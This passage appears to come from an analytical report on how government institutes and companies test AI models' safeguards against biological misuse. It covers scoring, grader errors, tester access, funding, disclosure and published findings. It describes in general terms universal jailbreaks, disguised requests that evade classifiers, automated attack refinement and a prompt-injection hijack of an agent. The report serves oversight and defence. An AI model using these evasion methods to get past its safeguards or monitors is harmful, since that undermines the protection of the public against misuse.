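Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the 160 flawed prompts without any jailbreak, collecting 50 answers to each from an older model. Their grader found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader, so much of its apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. These experiments did not concern biology or systems with several layers of safeguards. A rate based on the best of many attempts may exaggerate the danger where attackers can lose their accounts over failed attempts, but a rate based on one attempt does not account for an attacker's ability to try again.

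Anthropic's main measure, the number of serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts, adjusts for the amount of testing but still depends on how people test. Someone who sends thousands of careless attempts lowers the rate without making the system safer. To limit this, Anthropic counts only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because it assumes the others may not have been attacking the system. Some of the difference in rates between the first two of its four classifier versions and the last two may also come from changes to the test. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants old questions and rubrics to practise on.

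Counting the requests a jailbreak gets a model to answer shows how widely the jailbreak works, but not how good the answers are. Comparing the answers with those from a model without safeguards accounts for quality, but neither measure shows how hard the jailbreak was to find.

Expert-hours come closer to measuring the effort an attack would take, but they depend on who the experts are, what they already know about the system and which tools they have. The time is also difficult to record. Anthropic relies on participants' own reports for individual discoveries, but estimates the total time spent on its final version from usage logs, divided into five-minute blocks. Hours can also give a different result from other measures. Anthropic's exchange classifier and its two-stage version had almost the same number of serious weaknesses per attempt, but participants found the weaknesses in the two-stage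 version faster on average. This difference may be chance, since there were only two discoveries in one test and five in the other.

Expert hours are comparable only if the experts were working towards the same result. In one comparison of two systems, UK AISI measured the time until an attack achieved a high rate of compliance with biological requests. In another, it measured the time until a universal jailbreak extracted information almost as accurate as an undefended model's. An expert might reach the first goal well before the second. The time needed to invent a method also doesn't indicate how long someone else would need to copy it.

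OpenAI's report on the GPT-5 attack suggests also counting the flags that testers trigger while developing a jailbreak, since an ordinary user might lose the account before finishing it. The count is useful only if the developer acts on the flags in time, and test accounts often stay open after an ordinary user would have lost access. It also misses anyone who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else, since that person triggers none of the flags from the failed attempts.

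### Grading errors

Even when testers agree on the rule, the grader may apply it wrongly. US AISI describes two ways to use a rubric: a subject expert can judge the answer, or an AI system can do so, which is cheaper but can introduce further error. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors affect a reported success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the reported rate will be

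TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different mistakes. On the first system, its true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate is 0.16, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the measured success rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally easy to attack.

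Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often misread one model's way of responding safely as harmful, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Some attacks also impair a model so badly that it produces invented material, which a grader may accept as real help. In biology, an automated grader could likewise accept a fluent but false answer.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be on a well-defended system. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the grader recognises 90% of those but also marks 2% of the failures as successes. The reported success rate will be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes will be false.

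Successful attacks that the grader misses are harder to notice than false positives. If an attack disguises the model's answer to get it past a monitor, the grader may fail to recognise the answer too. In one set of comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even though the model might already have written something harmful. They acknowledge that this may have underestimated the attacks' success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. Specialists can check every reported success by hand, which removes most false positives, but finding missed successes would mean rereading a large sample of the apparent failures.

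## What testers are given, on whose terms, and what is published

When UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts and let them read the reasoning of the monitor they were trying to get past. These advantages helped the testers find weaknesses faster, but an attacker using the public product wouldn't have them, which makes it harder to estimate how long the same attack would take outside the test.

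### What the institutes received in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they gave testers in posts published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received for its work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes, which tested successive versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. CAISI also tested ChatGPT agent, but it looked for ways to hijack the agent, not to get biological help from it.

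| What testers received | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Non-public prototypes | Several early versions of the classifiers |
| Less protected models | Helpful-only versions | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Rules on content | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed policy, with specific forbidden requests and grading criteria |
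| Design information | Details of how the safeguards work | Architecture, known weaknesses and safeguards reports |
| The monitor's judgement | Its written reasoning | Classifier scores |
| Protections switched off | Selected safeguards and account enforcement | Several configurations with different protections |

Prototypes let testers start before the developer had settled the design. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing began again. A developer can rebuild a prototype without disturbing customers, so it can more easily fix basic design faults that testers report at this stage. But the results describe a version that may change before public release.

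A team with a helpful-only model does not spend days trying to extract a detailed answer that the model cannot give. Anthropic's range of versions also let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences.

Testers learn from policy documents which answers the developer wants to block. The line between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology is hard to guess from outside, and a team that guesses wrong may spend its time extracting answers the developer would give anyone. Anthropic also shared the weaknesses it already knew about, so the institutes did not have to rediscover them. Anthropic said this openness helped the teams focus on the most valuable areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses".

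Someone attacking the public product usually learns only whether the system blocked a request. A tester who can see the classifier's score also learns how close the decision was. Suppose the system blocks anything that scores above 0.50, and a tester's change lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.65. The attempt still fails, but the tester knows the change helped. OpenAI's reasoning monitor writes out its reasoning, so UK AISI could read why it had flagged one attempt and allowed another.

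Being able to switch off protections individually may save testers the most time. Suppose a system has three layers and the testers have 20 ideas for getting past each. If they learn only whether a complete attempt succeeded, they may have to try every combination, up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. If they can test each layer with the others switched off, they need at most 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 attempts to find out which ideas work. The real saving is likely to be smaller, because methods that each get past one layer may fail when combined, so the testers still have to try the complete attack. However, OpenAI would also have many chances to notice an outsider making thousands of attempts on the public product.

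The institutes also had regular contact with the engineers. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, and built custom configurations in response to the institute's results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

Researchers call access "black-box" if testers can only send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box" if they can also inspect the model's internals. The institutes' access in 2025 was between the two. Neither company listed the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) among the things it shared.

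### Depth against realism

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have these resources or conditions. It provided them because they made testing more efficient and exposed failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. Anthropic argues that deeper access lets testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses, and that a team that works on a system for months finds complex flaws that a single evaluation would miss. It relies on its public bounty programme for many varied attacks, and on specialists for subtle ones.

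The objection is that a success under these conditions exaggerates the danger from an ordinary attacker. If UK AISI finds a jailbreak in ten hours while able to see the monitor's reasoning, an equally skilled outsider might need a hundred hours or might never find it. Neither company explained how to convert hours with this access into hours without it. Readers therefore learn little about the public product from a headline that a government team "broke" a model's safeguards, unless it also states what help the team had.

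Testing without privileged access can instead underestimate the risk. A team with a few weeks and no inside knowledge may find nothing, while an attacker with a year, or many attackers working separately, eventually finds the flaw. Attackers may also know more than the developer assumes. Anthropic, for example, has published the general architecture of its classifiers. Its former employees know more, and stolen documents could reveal the rest. US AISI's draft guidance allows a developer to make up for a weak red team by making its task easier, and privileged access is one way of doing so.

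If well-equipped testers with full access search for a long time and fail, an outsider will probably fail too. If testers with no special access succeed, the danger is immediate, because others can do the same. The other two results are harder to interpret. Testers with full access may succeed in a way that an outsider couldn't, and testers without it may fail only because they ran out of time.

A developer can reduce the ambiguity by having testers search for an attack with full access, then repeat the finished attack on the complete product, using ordinary accounts and with every protection running. OpenAI's work with UK AISI covered part of this, ranging from tests of single answers to end-to-end tests of the product. But account enforcement was off, so the work could not show whether OpenAI would have banned an attacker before they finished.

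Even a realistic test covers only the version of the system that the developer supplies. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological-weapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic lowered its February assessment as a result. Even skilled testers would not have found this gap by attacking the public version of Claude, where the classifiers were running.

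To find such a gap, testers need access to the company's records and staff as well as its models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, made this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo was writing about AI systems that act against their developers, but the point applies equally to biological safeguards.

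### Voluntary agreements

Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign with CAISI's predecessor, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

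A developer can have an agreement with CAISI without anyone having tested its safeguards. NIST says developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which suits capability tests but not safeguard tests. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in experts from across the government. Those experts may understand biological weapons better than any private tester, but the public is unlikely to see classified results.

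Microsoft signed agreements with the US and UK governments on the same day in May. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft said it would work with CAISI on more systematic ways of testing AI systems under attack, including shared datasets and procedures. Its UK agreement covers research on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the effectiveness of the safeguards that address them. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the work in almost the same words and refers readers to Microsoft for more. Neither Microsoft nor UK AISI mentioned biology or committed to testing a particular model before release.

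Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum in December 2025 with UK AISI, which presented it as an extension of an existing partnership. The detailed accounts of government teams attacking biological safeguards still come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A research agreement is a weaker commitment than the repeated testing those two companies described, even if it later leads to such testing.

Because the agreements are voluntary, each side has some say over the scope. UK AISI said in October 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. But it needs the developer's consent for any access beyond what the public has. The developer decides which prototypes to share and when, and its policies can define what counts as misuse. UK AISI, for example, tested for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. If those policies allowed a dangerous answer,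 testers who followed them would not count it as a failure.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to continue a test. A developer that expects useful bug reports has a reason to share its internal documents, but it might share fewer if it expected the institute to embarrass it. The institute may also hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw its access, though there is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason.

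### Who pays the testers

The two governments fund their institutes, so neither institute depends on developers' fees. However, UK AISI runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, that is partly financed by OpenAI, whose products the institute examines. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the fund's total of more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, not for safeguard tests.

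Developers usually pay private testers themselves, as OpenAI does with its contracted biologists and Anthropic with its bounty participants. Payment can help a test, since scarce experts are unlikely to work for weeks unpaid. But it also lets the developer choose whom to hire again, which gives a testing firm that needs the next contract a reason to please the developer.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other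 significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. A company of Accenture's size could survive losing one contract more easily than a small testing group could, but Accenture also risks losing the joint business.

Non-profits can avoid taking the developer's money if they find other donors, as METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has done. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, but few groups can raise as much as METR. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable way to pay for this work, in a report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

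### Who writes the public account

Most of what outsiders know about the 2025 tests comes from the companies whose safeguards the institutes attacked. The day after the companies' posts, UK AISI published *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In it, UK AISI confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' websites for the rest. OpenAI, not the institute, made public the institute's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration.

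UK AISI publishes some results itself. In 2026, it released evaluations of the cyber capabilities of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a paper on an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks. The UK government also uses findings that it does not publish. It says the institute's results inform its daily dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and other countries. Officials may therefore know much more about a particular safeguard than the public does.

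The best reason for secrecy is to protect attack details. A description precise enough for another expert to check would often be precise enough to copy, and a method that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Lists of forbidden requests are sensitive too, because they show which questions specialists consider most useful to an attacker. Anthropic also cites the commercial value of some information, such as details of its training or computing resources, but withholding that information protects the company's business and only sometimes the public.

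The case against secrecy is that readers cannot check the developer's summary. A statement that safeguards became "substantially" stronger omits the starting point, the final measurement and the number of weaknesses still open. A company could describe the flaws it fixed at length and say little about the rest without writing anything false. The companies have disclosed some unflattering results, including the end-to-end attack on GPT-5 and the 11 months in which Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors. These disclosures make deliberate concealment less likely, but outsiders still have to trust the companies' choice of what to include.

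A developer could publish much of what readers need without giving attackers much help. It could report how many hours its testers worked, what access they had, how many serious weaknesses they reported, how many of those it had repaired by release, and whether the testers had approved its summary. Outside experts still could not repeat the test, but they could compare releases and notice if a developer had cut the testing time or withdrawn a form of access.

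When to publish findings is easier to settle than what to publish. Testers in computer security commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its assessors to do the same. The delay protects users as long as it has a limit. Without one, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by not finishing the repair.

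### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Later that month, the leaders of several large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord did not specify how much access evaluators would get or who would pay them.

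Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

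Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, the evaluator most relevant to biological misuse, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio helped Anthropic work out how a biological attacker would proceed, so it is reviewing a risk assessment in a field where it has advised the company.

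Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information a company regards as intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. NDTV quotes METR as promising that its report will describe the scope, access and limits of its work. Readers will then at least know where evidence is missing.

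OpenAI named the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors will study whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether internal monitoring would detect this. None of the projects OpenAI described involves attacking the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological misuse, so the pledge has so far added little to the testing of those safeguards.

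The terms show what similar agreements on biological safeguards might look like. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff the assessors meet.

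Control over testers' contact with staff matters because employees are often the only people who know that a safeguard was off or that a test went badly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

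### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework for managing those risks. The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators should get appropriate access, which could mean only prompting the model and seeing its answers for a minor update, or examining the model's internals for a more dangerous system.

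California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their protections. It does not oblige them to give a government institute the kind of access UK AISI had. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

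Laws that refer to a company's own framework are only as strict as the framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria that drew on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure written commitments, and a developer could test its safeguards more thoroughly than its framework requires.

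Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028, but an audit does not necessarily test safeguards. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedures and kept proper records without anyone trying to jailbreak the model.

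## What the British and American government institutes found

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it reported that government testers had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. Few government tests of biological safeguards have produced any public figures, and most published accounts leave out how long the testers worked. The table lists the main results that the companies and UK AISI published in 2025.

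| System | Testers | Access | Effort disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for ChatGPT agent (tested before July 2025) | UK AISI and CAISI | Prototypes; for UK AISI, also policy text and the monitor's reasoning | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| GPT-5 (tested before August 2025) | UK AISI and CAISI | Early access to the model; for UK AISI, also prototypes and internal information | None | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of them past every layer |
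| Anthropic's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (year to September 2025) | UK AISI and CAISI | Prototypes, classifier scores and several configurations | None | Universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, with no total |
| Unnamed leading system (2024–2025) | UK AISI | Not given with the result | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed leading system released six months later | UK AISI | Not given with the result | Over 7 hours | Newly developed universal jailbreak |

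### OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2025

The work that led to the seven attacks began on an older model, o3, which had an earlier set of protections. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that an attack had to get the model to answer. Over four rounds, the testers looked for methods that worked across those questions, and OpenAI patched what they found. The seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. This suggests that the weaknesses lay in something the two systems shared, such as the design of the monitors, and that a developer cannot assume a new model will resist old jailbreaks. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institutes the updated system for more tests.

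UK AISI probably found most or all of the attacks, though OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt. OpenAI gave both UK AISI and CAISI early access for this work and refers to the finders only as "they", but it singles out UK AISI's investigations as thorough and instructive.

UK AISI found several methods that overcame GPT-5's trained refusals without making its answers any worse. The model's average scores had suggested a better result, with safe responses to 92.1% of a set of difficult prompts from expert red-teamers, but an attacker needs only one method that keeps working. OpenAI reported that the monitor that reads the model's answers flagged the results of every method except one, so in this test most of the protection came from the monitor rather than the refusals.

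OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that UK AISI had also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks. A method that gets past a monitor may still fail against the model, and vice versa, which is presumably why OpenAI reported only one GPT-5 jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards at once.

OpenAI wrote in September that universal attacks, which succeed across a wide range of requests, had evaded its full moderation system near the end of the work. The jailbreak in the GPT-5 system card may have been one of them, but OpenAI does not say whether it was.

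UK AISI also found flaws in OpenAI's product configurations that allowed harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. The recall figures OpenAI publishes for its monitors count only content that the monitors read, so they do not include material that bypasses the monitors in this way. UK AISI could find these flaws because it tested the whole product, whereas testing the monitor alone on a prepared set of conversations would have missed them.

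UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August. OpenAI does not say whether these include the seven universal attacks, so the two numbers cannot be added. The count also gives little indication of severity, since one report might concern a faulty setting in a single product and another a jailbreak that works on almost any question. UK AISI reports finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic combined, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

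OpenAI's main reassurance is that an ordinary user could not have developed the worst attacks unnoticed. In the GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August, it wrote that creating the jailbreak that passed every layer "would have" set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. Five weeks later, it wrote of such attacks in general that usage monitoring would "likely" flag anyone who tried to develop one. The later wording fits the evidence better, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests and so saw the flags but never saw its enforcement process act on them. It has not published the number of flags, or how far the testers had got when the first ones appeared.

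There are still reasons to take the claim seriously. According to OpenAI, by the end of the summer universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and many flagged attempts. The testers were also reading the monitor's reasoning as they worked, and someone without that help would probably have needed more attempts and set off more flags.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's account of the government tests is harder to assess because it describes kinds of weakness without giving totals. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers over the year to September 2025. The account does not mention biology, but UK AISI describes its testing with Anthropic as biosecurity work.

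Some of the weaknesses involved prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to make a model behave in ways its designers did not intend. Others involved disguising harmful requests or answers so that the classifiers did not recognise them. The testers tailored some of these methods to Anthropic's defences. Three of the five examples Anthropic gives included universal jailbreaks. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of these, because it judged that blocking the single method would leave the underlying weakness in place.

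The testers also built automated systems that improve an attack step by step. Shortly before Anthropic published its account, they used one to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A jailbreak that works on only a few questions, or that gets poor answers, may therefore look harmless in a test report but still give an attacker something to build on.

Testers found some of the weaknesses before Anthropic deployed the classifiers and others afterwards, so for a time the public version of Claude had the weaknesses found later. Anthropic does not say for how long, or whether anyone outside the two institutes had found them.

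The institutes also examined Anthropic's reasoning. They commented on how it monitors its models after release and how quickly it responds to problems, and they identified assumptions about attackers that might need more evidence. Anthropic does not say which assumptions these were. A likely one is that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months. Both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this assumption, and nobody has tested it.

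Neither company published how many hours UK AISI or CAISI spent testing its safeguards that year, and each chose which examples to report. The two accounts therefore cannot be used to rank the companies' biological safeguards.

### What is public about CAISI's work on biology

CAISI's best-documented test of an OpenAI product concerned security, not biology. In July 2025 its team tried to hijack ChatGPT agent, meaning to take control of it while it was working for someone else. The team found two new security flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI model itself. OpenAI reports that the combination worked about half the time and, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

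Safeguards against hijacking are meant to protect the user by keeping the agent doing what the user wants, while safeguards against biological misuse have to stop the model from doing what the user wants, because the user is the attacker. A product could be strong against one threat and weak against the other, so the hijacking result is not evidence about biological safeguards in either direction.

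CAISI also worked on those safeguards. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave CAISI access to prototypes for tests with biological questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CAISI tested the model's safeguards and its biological and chemical capabilities under a newly signed agreement. Anthropic gave CAISI access to the same series of classifiers as UK AISI. But none of these accounts attributes a specific finding about biological safeguards to CAISI alone. OpenAI's detailed GPT-5 results are all UK AISI's, and Anthropic refers to "government red-teamers" without separating the two teams.

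More is public about CAISI's tests of what models can do. The most recent result on biology appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Before the model's release in April 2026, CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether it could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They used one version close to the released model and another that refused less often. The results did not indicate a broad increase in these capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

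The finding of "no broad increase" compares GPT-5.5 with an earlier model, and OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as possibly able to give a novice meaningful help. GPT-5.5 could still have improved on particular tasks. The scenarios also concerned experts, while OpenAI's formal threshold concerns novices. The result gives some reassurance that GPT-5.5 was not a sudden leap in biological capability, but it does not measure how hard the model's safeguards are to break.

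The public therefore cannot tell whether CAISI found few problems with biological safeguards or found many and kept them private. Secrecy would not be surprising, since CAISI's agreements allow classified testing and its partners include other government bodies.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The UK government described the results more gently in its announcement, writing that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" while praising "huge strides". UK AISI's description is more alarming, because many kinds of bypass would be of little use to an attacker, whereas its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information about as accurate as an unprotected model's.

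The finding covers every type of misuse that UK AISI tests, so it does not show that each jailbreak worked on biological requests. UK AISI also does not state alongside the finding how many systems it tried to break. It has studied more than 30 systems by various methods, but some of that research concerned capabilities or the behaviour of the models themselves.

Developers do not dispute the general conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find them. If every system has such a weakness, testers cannot tell a good safeguard from a bad one by whether they find a universal jailbreak, but they might be able to by how much effort it takes.

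UK AISI compared how much expert effort it took to bypass the biological misuse safeguards of two leading AI systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours, which UK AISI describes as about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks got the system to comply with a high proportion of harmful biological requests.

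The fortyfold difference is less informative than it looks, because the first expert was looking for a method that was already public, while the second had to invent one. If the first developer had blocked that method, an attacker would have had to look for another, and the time might have risen from ten minutes to an hour or a day. Some of the difference may therefore reflect one unrepaired weakness.

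Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of a search. The lengths of individual searches will then vary widely around their average. If each figure comes from one search and the observed ratio is 42, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600 (42 ÷ 39 to 42 × 39, where 39 is the critical value of the F distribution for two single observations). Real searches are probably more regular than this, which would narrow the range, but a single pair of tests is still too little data for a precise estimate of progress.

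The kind of attack each system required is stronger evidence than the ratio. The first system had a publicly known universal jailbreak, which is Anthropic's worst case. UK AISI found no such jailbreak for the second system in seven hours. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one used on the second system, which is plausible, but it did not measure this.

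UK AISI does not name the two systems or their developers. It attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, such as OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks. Mentioning OpenAI and Anthropic does not establish that either developed the second system. The two systems may have come from different developers, in which case the comparison would partly show that one company took safeguards more seriously than another.

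### Differences between developers, requests and open models

The second system was probably not typical, judging by UK AISI's other findings. The safeguards on some very recent models could be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. In a separate comparison using biological misuse requests, UK AISI measured how long experts needed to get answers almost as accurate as an unprotected model's. The time differed greatly between two recent models from different developers.

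An attacker can choose which model to use. If four equally capable models each take seven hours to break and a fifth takes ten minutes, the attacker needs only ten minutes. The average across the five, about five and a half hours, is a reasonable measure of the industry's effort but greatly overstates how long an attacker needs.

UK AISI attributes the variation to a company's general effort and to its decisions about which systems get the most advanced defences. One developer's models can therefore have different levels of protection. For example, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology but gave its new activation-based classifiers only to the two stronger ones. It fitted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, which may be reasonable, but a test of the strongest model would not show how well the weakest is protected.

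Protection also varies with the type of misuse. UK AISI often found the same model much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. It gives two reasons. Developers may build a monitor for only one category, so the others rely on the model's own refusals. A category with few legitimate uses is also easier to block without annoying customers.

The first reason probably matters more for biology. Much legitimate research overlaps with what a biological attacker would need, so blocking also hinders legitimate work there, yet developers have built dedicated monitors for biological misuse. Whichever reason matters more, tests on mixed sets of harmful requests are likely to understate how hard it is to get biological help from the same system, and biological tests will overstate how well the system resists other misuse.

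Models with open weights are the hardest to protect because anyone can download one, run it on their own hardware, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors supplied with it. The developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded. UK AISI's experts broke the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on well-defended closed models.

Expert attackers needed about as long to break the less well-defended closed systems as they did to break open models. A weakly protected commercial model may therefore offer an expert hardly more resistance than an open one, although its developer can still repair it and ban accounts. For open models, UK AISI mentions early evidence that developers could remove certain harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skills. It is unclear how well this works in practice, or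 how much useful knowledge it would also remove.

In UK AISI's data, more capable models were not much better at resisting attack (R² = 0.097). The institute compared each model's score on a set of difficult science questions with the average success rate of attacks on it in an AI agent security contest, which UK AISI ran with Gray Swan. The contest covered many kinds of malicious request and was not designed to test biological safeguards, so the result does not show how well biological monitors work on more capable models. It is still a reason not to expect protection to improve without separate work on it.

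### The public record in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards contain much less about government tests of biological safeguards, and the GPT-5.5 card reports none. Expert red-teamers did attack that model's biological safeguards, but OpenAI does not identify them or say how many hours they spent. They got past the model's refusals with sustained effort. The reasoning monitor caught the most important of these jailbreaks, and OpenAI states that the version it released blocked every severe jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. UK AISI's only safeguard test in the card covered cyber misuse, and it found a universal jailbreak after six hours.

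UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, in several rounds. OpenAI reports the results only for cyber security, where the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI does not say whether the rounds included biological requests. UK AISI may not have tried any, it may have tried them and found nothing, or OpenAI may have left out the result.

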